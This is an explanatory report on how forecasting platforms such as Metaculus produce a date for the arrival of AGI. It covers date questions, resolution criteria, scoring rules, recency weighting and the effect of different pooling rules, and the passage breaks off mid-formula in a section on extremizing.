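# How forecasting crowds put a date on a breakthrough that has few precedents

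## What is being forecast, and what does a forecast of a date look like?

Metaculus is a website that combines people's forecasts of future events into one, publishes the result while the outcome is still open, and scores each forecaster afterwards. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, one of its most-cited questions is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means roughly a single AI system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020, and in August 2025 its listed closing date was 24 December 2199. By 2026 Metaculus counted about 1,900 forecasters on it. News articles cite a single date from the forecast, which is a curve over a much wider range of dates.

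Many forecasting questions have a yes or a no for an answer, and the forecaster gives one probability, say 30% that something happens before 2030. A *date question* asks when an event will happen, and the forecaster answers with a probability *distribution* over dates, which sets out how likely the event is in every stretch of the calendar. Suppose someone in 2026 answers a date question whose range ends with the year 2099 like this:

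| By the start of | Probability that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% |

These figures are points on a *cumulative distribution*, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. The *median* is the date at which this probability reaches 50%, here the start of 2035, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before then as to happen later or never. The *interquartile range* covers the middle half of the probability, from the 25% date to the 75% date, here 2030 to 2050. The last 10% of the probability lies beyond the *upper bound*, the latest date on the question's scale.

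Subtracting one row from another gives the probability that the event happens between those dates. The forecast gives 25% to 2030–2034 and another 25% to 2035–2049. The second period is three times as long, so each year in it is on average a third as likely to be the year of the event. The most likely years are 2028 and 2029, at 7.5% each, well before the median. Lopsided forecasts like this one are common for breakthroughs, because the event cannot happen earlier than today but can happen arbitrarily late.

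On Metaculus, forecasters draw a probability curve with sliders, one for the position of its peak and others for its shape. They can combine up to five curves with different weights, which suits people who have two scenarios in mind. For example, someone may think that present methods will either succeed by about 2030 or fail, delaying the breakthrough until the 2060s. If they give both scenarios equal weight, the median falls between them, on a date they consider unlikely. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, or until Metaculus withdraws it automatically, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime. For a question open from 2020 to 2199, that is almost 18 years.

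The Community Prediction, Metaculus's published aggregate, gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones and has the same form as one person's answer. In August 2025 Metaculus showed a median of July 2032 for the AGI question, with quartiles at 28 November 2027 and December 2041 and 1.4% of the probability beyond 2199. The headline gives only the median, with the two quartiles in brackets. The crowd put a quarter of its probability later than December 2041, so the brackets don't mark the outer limits of what it thought possible.

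That last 1.4% covers both the chance that the event will come after 2199 and the chance that it will never come, because the format has no separate place for "never". Forecasters can put probability beyond 2199 because the upper bound is open. With a closed bound they can't, which makes sense for a vote share, since it cannot pass 100%.

Probability beyond the bound is also a good reason to publish a median instead of a mean. Moving the last 10% in the table above from 2100 to 2300 raises the mean by twenty years and leaves the median unchanged. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the Metaculus question on the play-money market Manifold, displays an expected year, which is a mean. The two sites could therefore show different headline dates even if their crowds agreed completely.

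### How a question ends

*Resolution* is the decision about what happened, and the *resolution criteria* are the written conditions that determine whether, and on what date, the event counts as having happened. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they go by the criteria; the background text only provides context. For the AGI question, the criteria, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces in part, require one software system to pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who try to unmask it and the assembly of a model car. The administrators judge whether a conversation test was good enough to count. Forecasters are therefore predicting the day on which some system meets these conditions. They may believe that AGI will exist years before or after that day, and the administrators may resolve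 the question long after it.

A date question can end in four ways. The simplest is that it resolves to a date. Metaculus resolved its question on the next international public health emergency as 23 July 2022, the day the World Health Organization declared one. If the range runs out before the event happens, the question resolves as out of range. This happened to a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster, which had not flown by the upper bound of 29 March 2022. Forecasters still receive a score, based on the probability they placed beyond the bound.

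The other two endings are not scored. Administrators resolve a question as *ambiguous* when the facts are too unclear, for instance because reports conflict or an expected data source is no longer available. They *annul* a question when its wording or assumptions failed, even though the facts may be clear, as with a question on fusion "ignition" that did not define the word. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023 and had previously used "ambiguous" for both cases, so older records do not separate them. Metaculus also acknowledges that questions are harder to write the further they extend into the future, since the criteria have to cover outcomes that nobody has thought of yet. When a question's range ends in 2199, there are many decades in which such outcomes could occur.

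### Who forecasts, and for what reward

Metaculus is an *aggregation platform*. Anyone can sign up and state their probabilities directly, and the site combines them. Forecasters stake no money, but they gain a public track record, places on yearly leaderboards, medals and sometimes a cash prize in a tournament. According to Metaculus, they are also motivated by the desire to be right and to contribute to a public resource.

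In a *prediction market*, participants don't have to state a probability. They buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. For example, a contract that pays one dollar and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Traders are rewarded with profit, which Metaculus criticizes in *Why I Reject the Comparison of Metaculus to Prediction Markets*, arguing that traders pursue money while forecasters pursue truth. A trader could fairly reply that the money goes to whoever turns out to be right. The profit motive has a more practical drawback for distant dates. *Scoring Rules*, an overview of ways to reward forecasters, notes that it discourages people from forecasting on long-term questions. A correct bet about 2060 can tie up the stake until 2060. Kalshi and Polymarket, the best-known markets, have millions of American users,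 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, but having more users does not remove this problem.

An *expert survey* chooses people for their knowledge of a field rather than their forecasting record. For example, researchers might send a questionnaire to people who have recently published AI papers and combine the replies. Respondents typically answer once and receive no score. They get a chance to share their views and perhaps a small fee, and they face no penalty for a careless answer.

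A *recruited panel* is a selected group of people who answer surveys repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a panel on AI, called LEAP, with monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its purpose as tracking the beliefs of experts, historically accurate forecasters and the general public. LEAP has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A *superforecaster* is a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. For LEAP, these were tournaments on geopolitics, including one sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

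Panels can pay forecasters for both effort and accuracy. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers members, who forecast the results of research projects, $200 for each of two half-years and another $300 to the most accurate group at the end. In return, they must complete at least 80% of the surveys. The organizers of such a panel know who its members are and can compare the same people over time, which is harder on an open website where the crowd keeps changing. Panels are also slow and expensive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

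AI systems now make forecasts too. Hürriyet Daily News reported that in September 2026 two of them took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest for humans and machines. But Metaculus excludes bots from its aggregates by default, so its published date for AGI still comes from human forecasters.

### Scores, and why they need many questions

A reward for accuracy can tempt people to misreport what they think. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a naive rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can raise their average score by exaggerating. Reporting 30% gives an average score of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, while reporting 10% gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66.

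A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what they believe. The best-known one, the Brier score, is the squared error, as in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026): the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and as 0 if it does not, and the score is the square of the gap between that number and the reported probability. Low scores are good. For the same forecaster the expected scores are:

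- report 30%: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21
- report 10%: 0.3 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.25

Someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

A distribution over dates contains a yes-or-no forecast for every date, of whether the event will have happened by then. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, defines a score for the whole distribution, the continuous ranked probability score, as the integral of the Brier score over all those dates. Metaculus uses another proper rule, the log score. For a date question, this is the logarithm of the density the forecaster placed on the actual date, after a small uniform addition that prevents extreme penalties. Only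 the density at that date counts, so two forecasters who gave it the same density get the same score, even if one put the rest of the probability on neighbouring years and the other put it a century away.

Metaculus also averages scores over the whole time from a question's opening to its scheduled close, counting any time after an early resolution as zero. This rule keeps people from gaming questions that can only resolve early in one direction, but it weakens the incentive on very long questions. If a question were scheduled to run from August 2020 to December 2199 and the event happened at the start of 2035, forecasters would have earned scores for about 8% of the period and zeros for the rest. The rule would still reward honest forecasts, but only slightly.

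A single score shows little about a forecaster. If an event with a forecast of 30% happens, the forecast may have been poor, or this may have been one of the three cases in ten that it allowed for. Telling these apart requires checking *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Metaculus, for example, says that things its Community Prediction rates 70% likely happen roughly 70% of the time. This check needs many forecasts. If ten independent events each have a true chance of 70%, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time, so such a result is weak evidence of poor calibration. With a thousand such events, a count of five hundred or fewer is practically impossible. For date questions, the equivalent check is whether about half of the outcomes fall inside the forecasts' interquartile ranges. On a single question, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster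 has a 50% chance of the outcome falling outside the range.

The AGI question will resolve at most once, and few questions resemble it. Readers who trust the crowd's date must therefore rely on its record on other subjects, such as elections or epidemics, and assume that the skill carries over. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, finds limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI or to long-range forecasts.

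The scarcity of cases also deprives forecasters of their usual starting point, a *reference class*. This is a set of past cases from which they take a base rate, such as the share of new rockets that failed on their first flight. The first general AI system has no obvious reference class. One forecaster may compare it with earlier milestones in AI, another with fusion power or famous open problems in mathematics. Both will find few *resolved analogues*, which are earlier questions about a comparable breakthrough whose outcome is known. Their median dates can be decades apart, and they will have no outcome by which to judge their comparisons until the question resolves.

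## How does a platform turn many forecasts into one estimate?

Metaculus computes the Community Prediction in four steps:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person, and leave out any that its author has withdrawn.
2. Number these standing forecasts from the oldest, which is number 1, to the newest.
3. Give forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
4. Combine the weighted forecasts into one.

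According to Metaculus, the aim is an aggregate that responds to big changes of opinion but is fairly insensitive to outliers.

The fourth step depends on the type of question. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes a *weighted median*. It sorts the probabilities from lowest to highest, adds up their weights in that order, and picks the probability at which the sum passes half of the total weight. For a date question, it takes a weighted average of the forecasters' distributions, so the crowd's probability that the event has happened by a given date is the weighted average of the individual probabilities. Statisticians call this a *linear pool*.

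For example, suppose three people forecast one after another, giving probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20% that AGI arrives before 2035. Their weights are e^√1, e^√2 and e^√3, or 22%, 33% and 45% of the total. On a yes-or-no question about 2035, the lowest forecast has 45% of the weight and the middle one brings the sum past half, to 78%, so the crowd's answer is 60%. On a date question, the same forecasts put the crowd's curve at 0.22 × 80% + 0.33 × 60% + 0.45 × 20%, or about 46%, at the start of 2035. If the newest forecaster went down from 20% to 1%, the yes-or-no answer would stay at 60%, but the date curve would drop to 38%.

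Metaculus sets its headline date where the averaged curve crosses 50%. This date generally differs from the median of the forecasters' own median dates.

### How much weight the newest forecasts carry

If 1,800 of the roughly 1,900 people who have forecast on the AGI question have a standing forecast, the formula distributes the weight like this:

| Forecasts | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
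| Newest 1 | 1.2% |
| Newest 42 | 40% |
| Newest 57 | 50% |
| Newest 84 | 64% |
| Newest 180 | 89% |
| Newest 360 | 99% |
| Oldest 900 | 0.0003% |

A forecast has 1/e, or 37%, of the newest forecast's weight when its √n is 1 lower than the newest one's. With 1,800 standing forecasts, the newest has a √n of about 42.4, and the forecast with 37% of its weight is 84 places back. With N standing forecasts, the distance is 2√N − 1 places, so a crowd four times as large only about doubles the group that carries most of the weight. Metaculus has a similar rule of thumb that about √N people, or 42 here, need to forecast or update to change the aggregate substantially.

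The phrase "1,800 forecasters predict" is therefore misleading. The 1,800 includes everyone with a standing forecast, but the date mostly reflects the last hundred or so people to submit one. The newest forecast alone has over 4,000 times the weight of the oldest 900 combined. If those 900 people had all answered 2027, or all answered 2100, the published median would have changed by less than a day.

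It makes sense to discount old forecasts, because someone who answered in 2021 and never came back had not seen ChatGPT and may no longer hold the same view. The drawback is that discounting gives more weight to frequent visitors and to people whom a news story has just brought to the site. Forecasters can also *reaffirm* a forecast by submitting it again, which makes it count as recent. If people who expect AGI soon do this more often than people who don't, the published date will move earlier without anyone changing their mind.

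Random noise is a smaller problem. Statisticians measure how much a weighted average reduces noise by its *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,800 standing forecasts, this is about 164. If forecasters' probabilities for some date typically differ from the average by 30 percentage points and their errors are independent, chance would move the crowd's probability by about 30/√164, or 2.3 points, versus 0.7 points if all 1,800 counted equally. Both are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

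Errors that many people share do not average out, however large the crowd. Forecasters can come to share an error by copying one another, so Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens to keep the first few forecasts from anchoring the rest. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* looks for such herding among Metaculus users and finds little evidence of it. It does find that forecasters like to enter the current median and strongly prefer multiples of five. Even forecasters who never copy each other can make the same mistake after reading the same news.

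The weights in Metaculus's Community Prediction depend only on the order of the forecasts, not on their age, although Metaculus describes it as time-weighted. If one person a day updates the AGI question, the newest 84 forecasts cover twelve weeks. If a new AI system prompts 84 people to forecast over a weekend, their forecasts have over 64% of the weight by Monday. If a question gets no new forecasts, one made years ago keeps its full influence.

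### Automatic withdrawal

Metaculus also automatically withdraws old forecasts after 10% of a question's lifetime. Forecasters receive a reminder beforehand, can keep a forecast active by updating or reaffirming it, and can change the percentage in their settings. After the withdrawal, they stop earning scores on the question and no longer count towards the Community Prediction. Metaculus doesn't recalculate earlier predictions on the chart.

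By default, a Metaculus forecast expires after about five weeks on a question that is open for one year. On the AGI question, the limit is almost 18 years, so a forecast from the opening day would stand until the middle of 2038. Metaculus doesn't specify in its FAQ whether the rule covers forecasts that predate it. This makes no difference to the AGI question yet, because no forecast there is old enough to expire at the default setting. The rule hardly affects long-running questions, where forecasts have the most time to become stale, so Metaculus has to rely on weights to limit the influence of old forecasts.

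Withdrawals of old forecasts would also shift weight toward the newest ones. Old forecasts carry almost no weight themselves, but they lengthen the queue, and the weights of newer forecasts depend on their positions in it. If the 900 oldest forecasters withdrew, the newest 84 would carry 77% of the weight instead of 64%.

### Should better forecasters count for more?

The Community Prediction doesn't account for skill, so a first-time forecaster gets the same weight as a veteran with an excellent record who forecasts at about the same time. Until November 2024, Metaculus maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records. It also pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%, a step known as *extremizing*, on the grounds that forecasters hold partly different information and their average is often too cautious.

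The weighted Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 (lower is better). The gap was wider on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, at 0.182 against 0.207. But on questions answered with a distribution, which include date questions, the two had about the same continuous ranked probability score, and the Community Prediction had the better log score, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Metaculus therefore probably lost little accuracy on the date of AGI when it retired the weighted version.

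Brier scores like these also depend on when the forecasts are taken. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives Metaculus's score as 0.092 for forecasts taken at resolution and 0.126 for forecasts taken over the whole life of a question. By the time a question resolves, the answer is often nearly known. A score of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the forecasts were taken, and comparing two aggregates is fair only if both are measured at the same times.

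A simpler way to use forecasters' skill is to ask only the best ones. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, the employee ranked the participants by their reputation before it opened. Reputation measures how well someone did relative to others on earlier questions. The employee then recomputed the Community Prediction from only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 people, and also from everyone else.

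None of the small groups clearly beat the full crowd. The top five did worse on average than everyone outside the top five. The top thirty did better than the remaining forecasters on questions with fewer than 200 participants, but worse on questions with more. Dropping the lowest-ranked people also made the crowd slightly worse. The Metaculus Prediction beat the other methods in most comparisons, so past performance does contain some useful information. Giving good forecasters more weight seems to work better than discarding everyone else.

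One likely reason is that the test measured accuracy over the whole time a question was open. With 200 participants, someone usually updates soon after important news, while five people may leave old forecasts unchanged for months. The ranking was also imperfect, because new members started with a slightly negative reputation, so the "worst" forecasters may often just have been newcomers. And the top forecasters were volunteers who happened to answer a question, whereas members of a recruited panel are paid and have agreed to put in the time. The result is a good argument against picking a handful of names from a website's leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a large crowd would beat a team of superforecasters. It is also weak evidence about very long questions, where nobody has a record.

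### Better ways to discount old forecasts

Weighting by recency seems to help. In a test on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, applying the recency weights lowered the Brier score of the average probability from 0.138 to 0.122, a much larger improvement than the Metaculus Prediction achieved on the 2021 questions.

But discounting too quickly can do harm. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, in *Kairosis*, compared several ways of weighting on 650 Metaculus questions. They measured each aggregate early, midway and late in the life of a question and averaged the results:

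| Weights used in the median | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All forecasts equal | 0.143 |
| Only the newest 20% | 0.143 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 |

With exponential decay, each forecast had 90% of the weight of the next newer one, so the newest ten carried about 65% of the total weight. On a question with 893 forecasts, the average in this data set, the Metaculus formula would give the same share to the newest 59 or so. Hassoun and colleagues did not test that formula. Their data also did not identify forecasters, so one person's repeated forecasts could all count, whereas Metaculus keeps only each person's latest.

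Kairosis, their own method, weights each forecast by the probability that it came after the crowd's most recent change of opinion. A forecast from last month may be almost as good as one from today if nothing has happened since, but nearly worthless if there was important news last week. For each point in the sequence of forecasts, the method estimates the probability that the latest change happened there. It sorts the forecasts into five equal bins, from 0–20% up to 80–100%, and compares how they fall into the bins before and after that point. The probability is higher if the later forecasts agree closely with each other but differ from the earlier ones.

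Suppose the method assigns a 30% chance that opinion last changed in June and a 70% chance that it last changed in August. A September forecast then gets a weight of 1, a July forecast gets 0.3, and a May forecast gets 0. If the method detects no clear change, the weights stay close to an exponential decay.

Hassoun and colleagues illustrate this with a question from 2017 on whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019. A burst of new forecasts in early August was higher than the earlier ones. In an aggregate computed that October, forecasts made after the burst received weights between 0.8 and 1, and those made before it received less than 0.25. The burst would not have produced this difference in weights without a change in the distribution of the forecasts.

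On average across questions, kairosis had about 6% less error than the unweighted median. The gain is modest but fairly consistent, and the results changed little across a reasonable range of settings. The advantage was smaller in a preliminary test on numerical questions, which used single numbers instead of whole distributions. Questions in the main test were open for 145 days on average. Nobody knows whether the method would help on a question that may run for decades, where opinion can drift for years without a sharp break. Kairosis also estimates what the crowd currently thinks, so it is still wrong when the crowd is wrong. Hassoun and colleagues show cases in which the crowd moved in the wrong direction and kairosis followed it closely.

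### How a market price aggregates

A prediction market combines forecasts into a price through trading, so it needs no formula for weighting forecasters. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays one dollar if AGI arrives before 2035. Someone who thinks the probability is 40% expects to gain ten cents per contract and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, while someone who thinks it is 20% has a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price settles when neither side wants to risk more money at that price.

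In a simple model, all traders bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a well-known rule for growing money without risking ruin. The price is then the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. For example, suppose one trader has $900 and puts the probability at 20%, while another has $100 and puts it at 70%. The weighted average is (900 × 20% + 100 × 70%) / 1,000 = 25%. At a price of 25 cents, the second trader spends $60 on 240 contracts that pay if the event happens. The first spends $180 on 240 contracts, at 75 cents each, that pay if it doesn't. The two bets match, so the price can stay at 25 cents.

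Real traders don't follow this rule exactly, but their influence depends on how much money they have and how much of it they will risk. The number of people on each side matters much less. A market also rewards skill, since people who were right before have more to bet with now. This works slowly for distant events, where traders must tie up money for years. A comparison published by Metaculus found that its Community Prediction was more accurate on average than prices on Manifold, the play-money market, for yes-or-no questions that ran on both sites.

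To forecast a date, a market can offer separate contracts for different deadlines, or a single contract that pays more the later the event happens. The fair price of the single contract depends on the average date, so the price gives a mean rather than a median.

The expected year on Manifold's mirror of the Metaculus question on AGI, which resolves by the same criteria, is such a mean. In April 2026 it was about 2036, with 23 traders, while the Metaculus median was about 2032. A long tail of late dates makes a distribution's mean later than its median, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that Manifold's traders expected AGI four years later than Metaculus's forecasters. The example forecast in the report's first table has a median of 2035, but its mean is about 2047, even if we place its last 10% exactly at 2100 and spread the rest evenly between the table's dates.

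Metaculus's own curve from August 2025 allows a rough check. Its quartiles were November 2027, July 2032 and December 2041, with 1.4% of the probability beyond 2199. The mean is 2036 if each of the first three quarters of the probability is spread evenly over its range of dates, the final 1.4% is counted as 2200, and the rest of the last quarter unrealistically all falls in December 2041. Any realistic tail would make the mean later. Manifold's traders may therefore have expected AGI *earlier* than Metaculus's forecasters did, despite Manifold's later headline figure. The comparison is loose because the curve is eight months older than Manifold's figure, and Manifold's scale appears to stop at 2100, which would make its mean earlier. Manifold also had only 23 traders, so one person with enough play money could have moved its figure by years.

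Neither the median nor the mean is always the better summary. *Metaculus and medians* criticises the use of the median for a forecast of monkeypox infections in 2022, for which Metaculus reported about 248,000. The post argues that this number was too low by a factor of four to seven because it gave so little weight to the chance of a very large outbreak. Someone deciding how many vaccines to buy needs to take that chance into account. For a date, the mean is usually less useful than the median, because the very late dates that make it later matter little to someone planning for the 2030s.

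## How much does the answer depend on the pooling rule?

Metaculus combines date forecasts by averaging the probabilities at each date, but other methods are also reasonable. The choice hardly matters when forecasters roughly agree, but it can move the median by decades when they disagree widely.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla forecast a breakthrough. Each of them believes in a constant *hazard rate*, which is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Anna's rate is 20% a year, Ben's is 5% and Carla's is 1%. If the rate λ applies continuously, the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

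F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

The cumulative probability reaches 50% after 0.693/λ years, so Anna's median is 3.5 years away, Ben's 13.9 and Carla's 69.3. For simplicity, all three forecasts get equal weight here, whereas Metaculus gives more weight to recent ones.

### Four rules

Written as a formula for *n* forecasters, Metaculus's *linear pool* is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

For Anna, Ben and Carla, the linear pool reaches 50% when e^(−0.2t) + e^(−0.05t) + e^(−0.01t) = 1.5. Trial and error gives *t* = 12.5 years, where the three terms are 0.08, 0.54 and 0.88. The linear pool makes sense if one of the three forecasters has the right curve and each is equally likely to be the one who does.

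*Quantile averaging* averages the dates at each probability level. If Qᵢ(p) is the date by which forecaster *i* thinks the event has happened with probability *p*, then

Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n.

The pooled median is the average of the three medians, (3.5 + 13.9 + 69.3)/3 = 28.9 years. This makes sense if everyone is estimating the same curve and places it somewhat too early or too late, with errors that cancel out on average. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, by Yu, Taylor and Meng, describes the difference on a graph of the cumulative curves, where the linear pool averages vertically and quantile averaging averages horizontally.

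The *logarithmic pool* takes the geometric mean of the densities, and a constant *c* scales the result so that the total probability is 1:

f(t) = c × [f₁(t) × f₂(t) × … × fₙ(t)]^(1/n)

A forecaster with a constant hazard rate λ has the density λe^(−λt). Taking the geometric mean of the three forecasters' densities averages their exponents, so the pooled curve also has a constant hazard rate, (20% + 5% + 1%)/3 = 8.67% a year. Its median is 0.693/0.0867 = 8.0 years. This rule makes sense if a very low density reflects real knowledge, because one forecaster who considers a breakthrough nearly impossible in some period can make it nearly impossible in the pooled forecast.

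The *median of medians* is the middle value of the forecasters' medians, m = median(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ). Here it is Ben's, 13.9 years. This rule makes sense if most forecasters are sensible but a few may be wildly wrong. The result doesn't depend on how far away the other medians are or how uncertain each forecaster is. Taking the median of the 25% dates and of the 75% dates also gives Ben's quartiles.

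For any curve with a constant hazard rate λ, the 25% date is 0.288/λ and the 75% date is 1.386/λ, which gives the quartiles of the logarithmic pool directly. Quantile averaging also produces a constant hazard rate here. The forecasters' average waiting times are 5, 20 and 100 years, with a mean of 41.7 years, so the rate is 1/41.7, or 2.4% a year. For the linear pool, the three exponential terms must add up to 2.25 at the 25% date and 0.75 at the 75% date.

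| Rule | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Chance of no event within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 3.3 years | 8.0 years | 16.0 years | 0.02% |
| Linear pool | 3.9 years | 12.5 years | 44.4 years | 12.5% |
| Median of medians (and of quartiles) | 5.8 years | 13.9 years | 27.7 years | 0.7% |
| Quantile averaging | 12.0 years | 28.9 years | 57.8 years | 9.1% |

The same three forecasts can therefore produce a headline of 8 years or 29 years. The results differ even more in the last column. Carla thinks there is a 37% chance that the breakthrough won't happen within a century, and the logarithmic pool reduces this to about one in 6,000.

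With hazard rates of 6%, 5% and 4%, all four medians would lie between 13.9 and 14.2 years. The pooling rule matters for the AGI question because people's forecasts for it differ so much.

### Which forecasters move the answer

The rules also differ in which extreme forecasts affect them most. The table below shows the pooled median, in years, after a tenfold change in Carla's or Anna's hazard rate.

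| Change | Logarithmic | Linear | Median of medians | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 28.9 |
| Carla says 0.1% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 15.2 | 13.9 | 236.8 |
| Anna says 200% instead of 20% | 1.0 | 10.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |

A single forecaster who expects the event in the distant future can move the quantile average by centuries, and one who expects it within months can have a similar effect on the logarithmic pool. The linear pool limits both effects because no forecaster can move the pooled probability at any date by more than their own weight.

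Quantile averaging has another problem with breakthroughs. If Carla thought that the event would probably never happen, she would have no median date to average. The linear pool can still use her forecast, because she has a probability for every date.

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that it is *externally Bayesian*, which means that if forecasters agree on the strength of new evidence, the pooled forecast is the same whether they update before or after pooling. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) cites this property in its list of pooling rules.

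Suppose five years pass without a breakthrough. Anna, Ben and Carla each assume a constant hazard rate, so their curves for the remaining time are unchanged. The logarithmic pool puts the median another 8.0 years away, whether one pools their new curves or updates the old pooled curve. The linear pool gives 12.5 years if one pools the new curves, but 21.0 if one updates the old pooled curve. Five uneventful years are much less likely on Anna's view than on Carla's, so updating the pooled curve cuts Anna's weight from 33% to 18% and raises Carla's to 45%.

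This shift in weight, often presented as a defect of the linear pool, seems sensible if one of the three forecasters is right and we don't know which. But a platform that pools everyone's newest curves never makes the shift, so Anna can keep predicting a breakthrough within a few years and her forecasts will keep their weight as the years pass.

### How wide should the pooled curve be?

A pooled forecast can have a reasonable median and still be too narrow or too wide. One way to check is to look up, for each resolved question, the probability the forecast gave to the event happening by its actual date. For a calibrated forecaster, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a variance of 1/12. If they cluster around the middle, the variance is lower and the forecasts were *overdispersed*, or too wide.

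Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) use this measure in *Combining Predictive Distributions* to prove that a linear pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed member. The pool's value on each question is the weighted average of the members' values, so its variance cannot exceed the largest variance among the members. If the members differ and each has the right dispersion, the pool is too wide. For example, if two calibrated forecasters have values with a correlation of 0.5, pooling them with equal weights lowers the variance from 1/12 to 1/16.

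A linear pool of well-calibrated forecasters is underconfident. This can be useful in practice, because individual forecasts are often too narrow and pooling widens them. Gneiting and Ranjan study pools with an adjustable width, including one that passes the pooled probabilities through a flexible curve. Fitting that curve requires past outcomes, which is a problem for a question with no resolved analogues.

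Quantile averaging does not widen the forecast in this way. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show that it has the same mean as the linear pool but a lower variance, and they therefore call it sharper. Cooke shows that the average of the forecasters' own variances lies between the variances of the two pools. In the example, both pools have a mean of 41.7 years, but the standard deviation is 72 years for the linear pool and 42 for quantile averaging.

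But a lower variance does not guarantee a narrower interquartile range. In the example, the range is 46 years wide under quantile averaging and 41 under the linear pool, so a reader who sees only the quartiles would conclude that the linear pool is sharper. The linear pool still has the higher variance because variance depends heavily on very late dates, and its 95% date is 190 years away, compared with 125 under quantile averaging.

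The evidence on which width is better is mixed. Lichtendahl and his coauthors compared the two rules on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

Cooke reached a less favourable result for quantile averaging, using 49 studies in which 530 experts gave probability ranges for quantities in their own fields. The organizers knew the true values of 580 of the quantities, so the pooled ranges could be tested against them. At the 5% significance level, quantile averaging failed the test of statistical accuracy in 28 of the 49 studies, while the equally weighted linear pool failed in only two. The two rules were much closer when accuracy was multiplied by a measure of how informative the forecasts were, with average scores of 0.14 for quantile averaging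 and 0.15 for the linear pool.

Much of this comes from the experts' overconfidence. Only 26% of them would have passed the accuracy test individually. Quantile averaging largely preserves the width of their ranges, and so their overconfidence, while the linear pool widens the combined range when their forecasts differ. Yu and colleagues found in forecasts of Covid deaths that the better rule can depend on the part of the curve, for example one in the tails and the other in the middle. They propose a method that gradually switches between the two, but its settings also have to come from past data.

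For the date of AGI, the linear pool seems the safer choice because it is wider. Anna gives a 2% chance that AGI won't arrive within 20 years, while Carla gives 82%. With disagreement this strong, at least some of the three forecasters' curves are too narrow.

### When to extremize

Extremizing makes a pooled forecast more confident. Satopää and Ungar (2015) explain why this can be right in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. If several people each give an event a 90% chance based on different evidence, their combined evidence should support more than 90%. An average or median still gives 90%, because it only reduces noise and doesn't add up information.

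How much to extremize depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Suppose two people start from even odds and each finds evidence that raises their odds to 9 to 1. If the evidence is independent, the combined odds are 81 to 1, or almost 99%. If both read the same article, they should stay at 90%. Neyman (2024) makes the same point with medical tests in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. If one test tends to give a false positive whenever another does, a patient who tests positive on both and treats the results as independent will be too worried.

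Satopää and Ungar also point out that extremizing should push a forecast away from what someone without any special information would believe, and not, as it is often described, towards 0% or 100%. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, extremizing should raise the forecast, even though 30% is closer to 0% than to 100%.

Neyman and Roughgarden derive a specific amount in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). Their rule is

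extremized estimate = baseline + d × (average − baseline),

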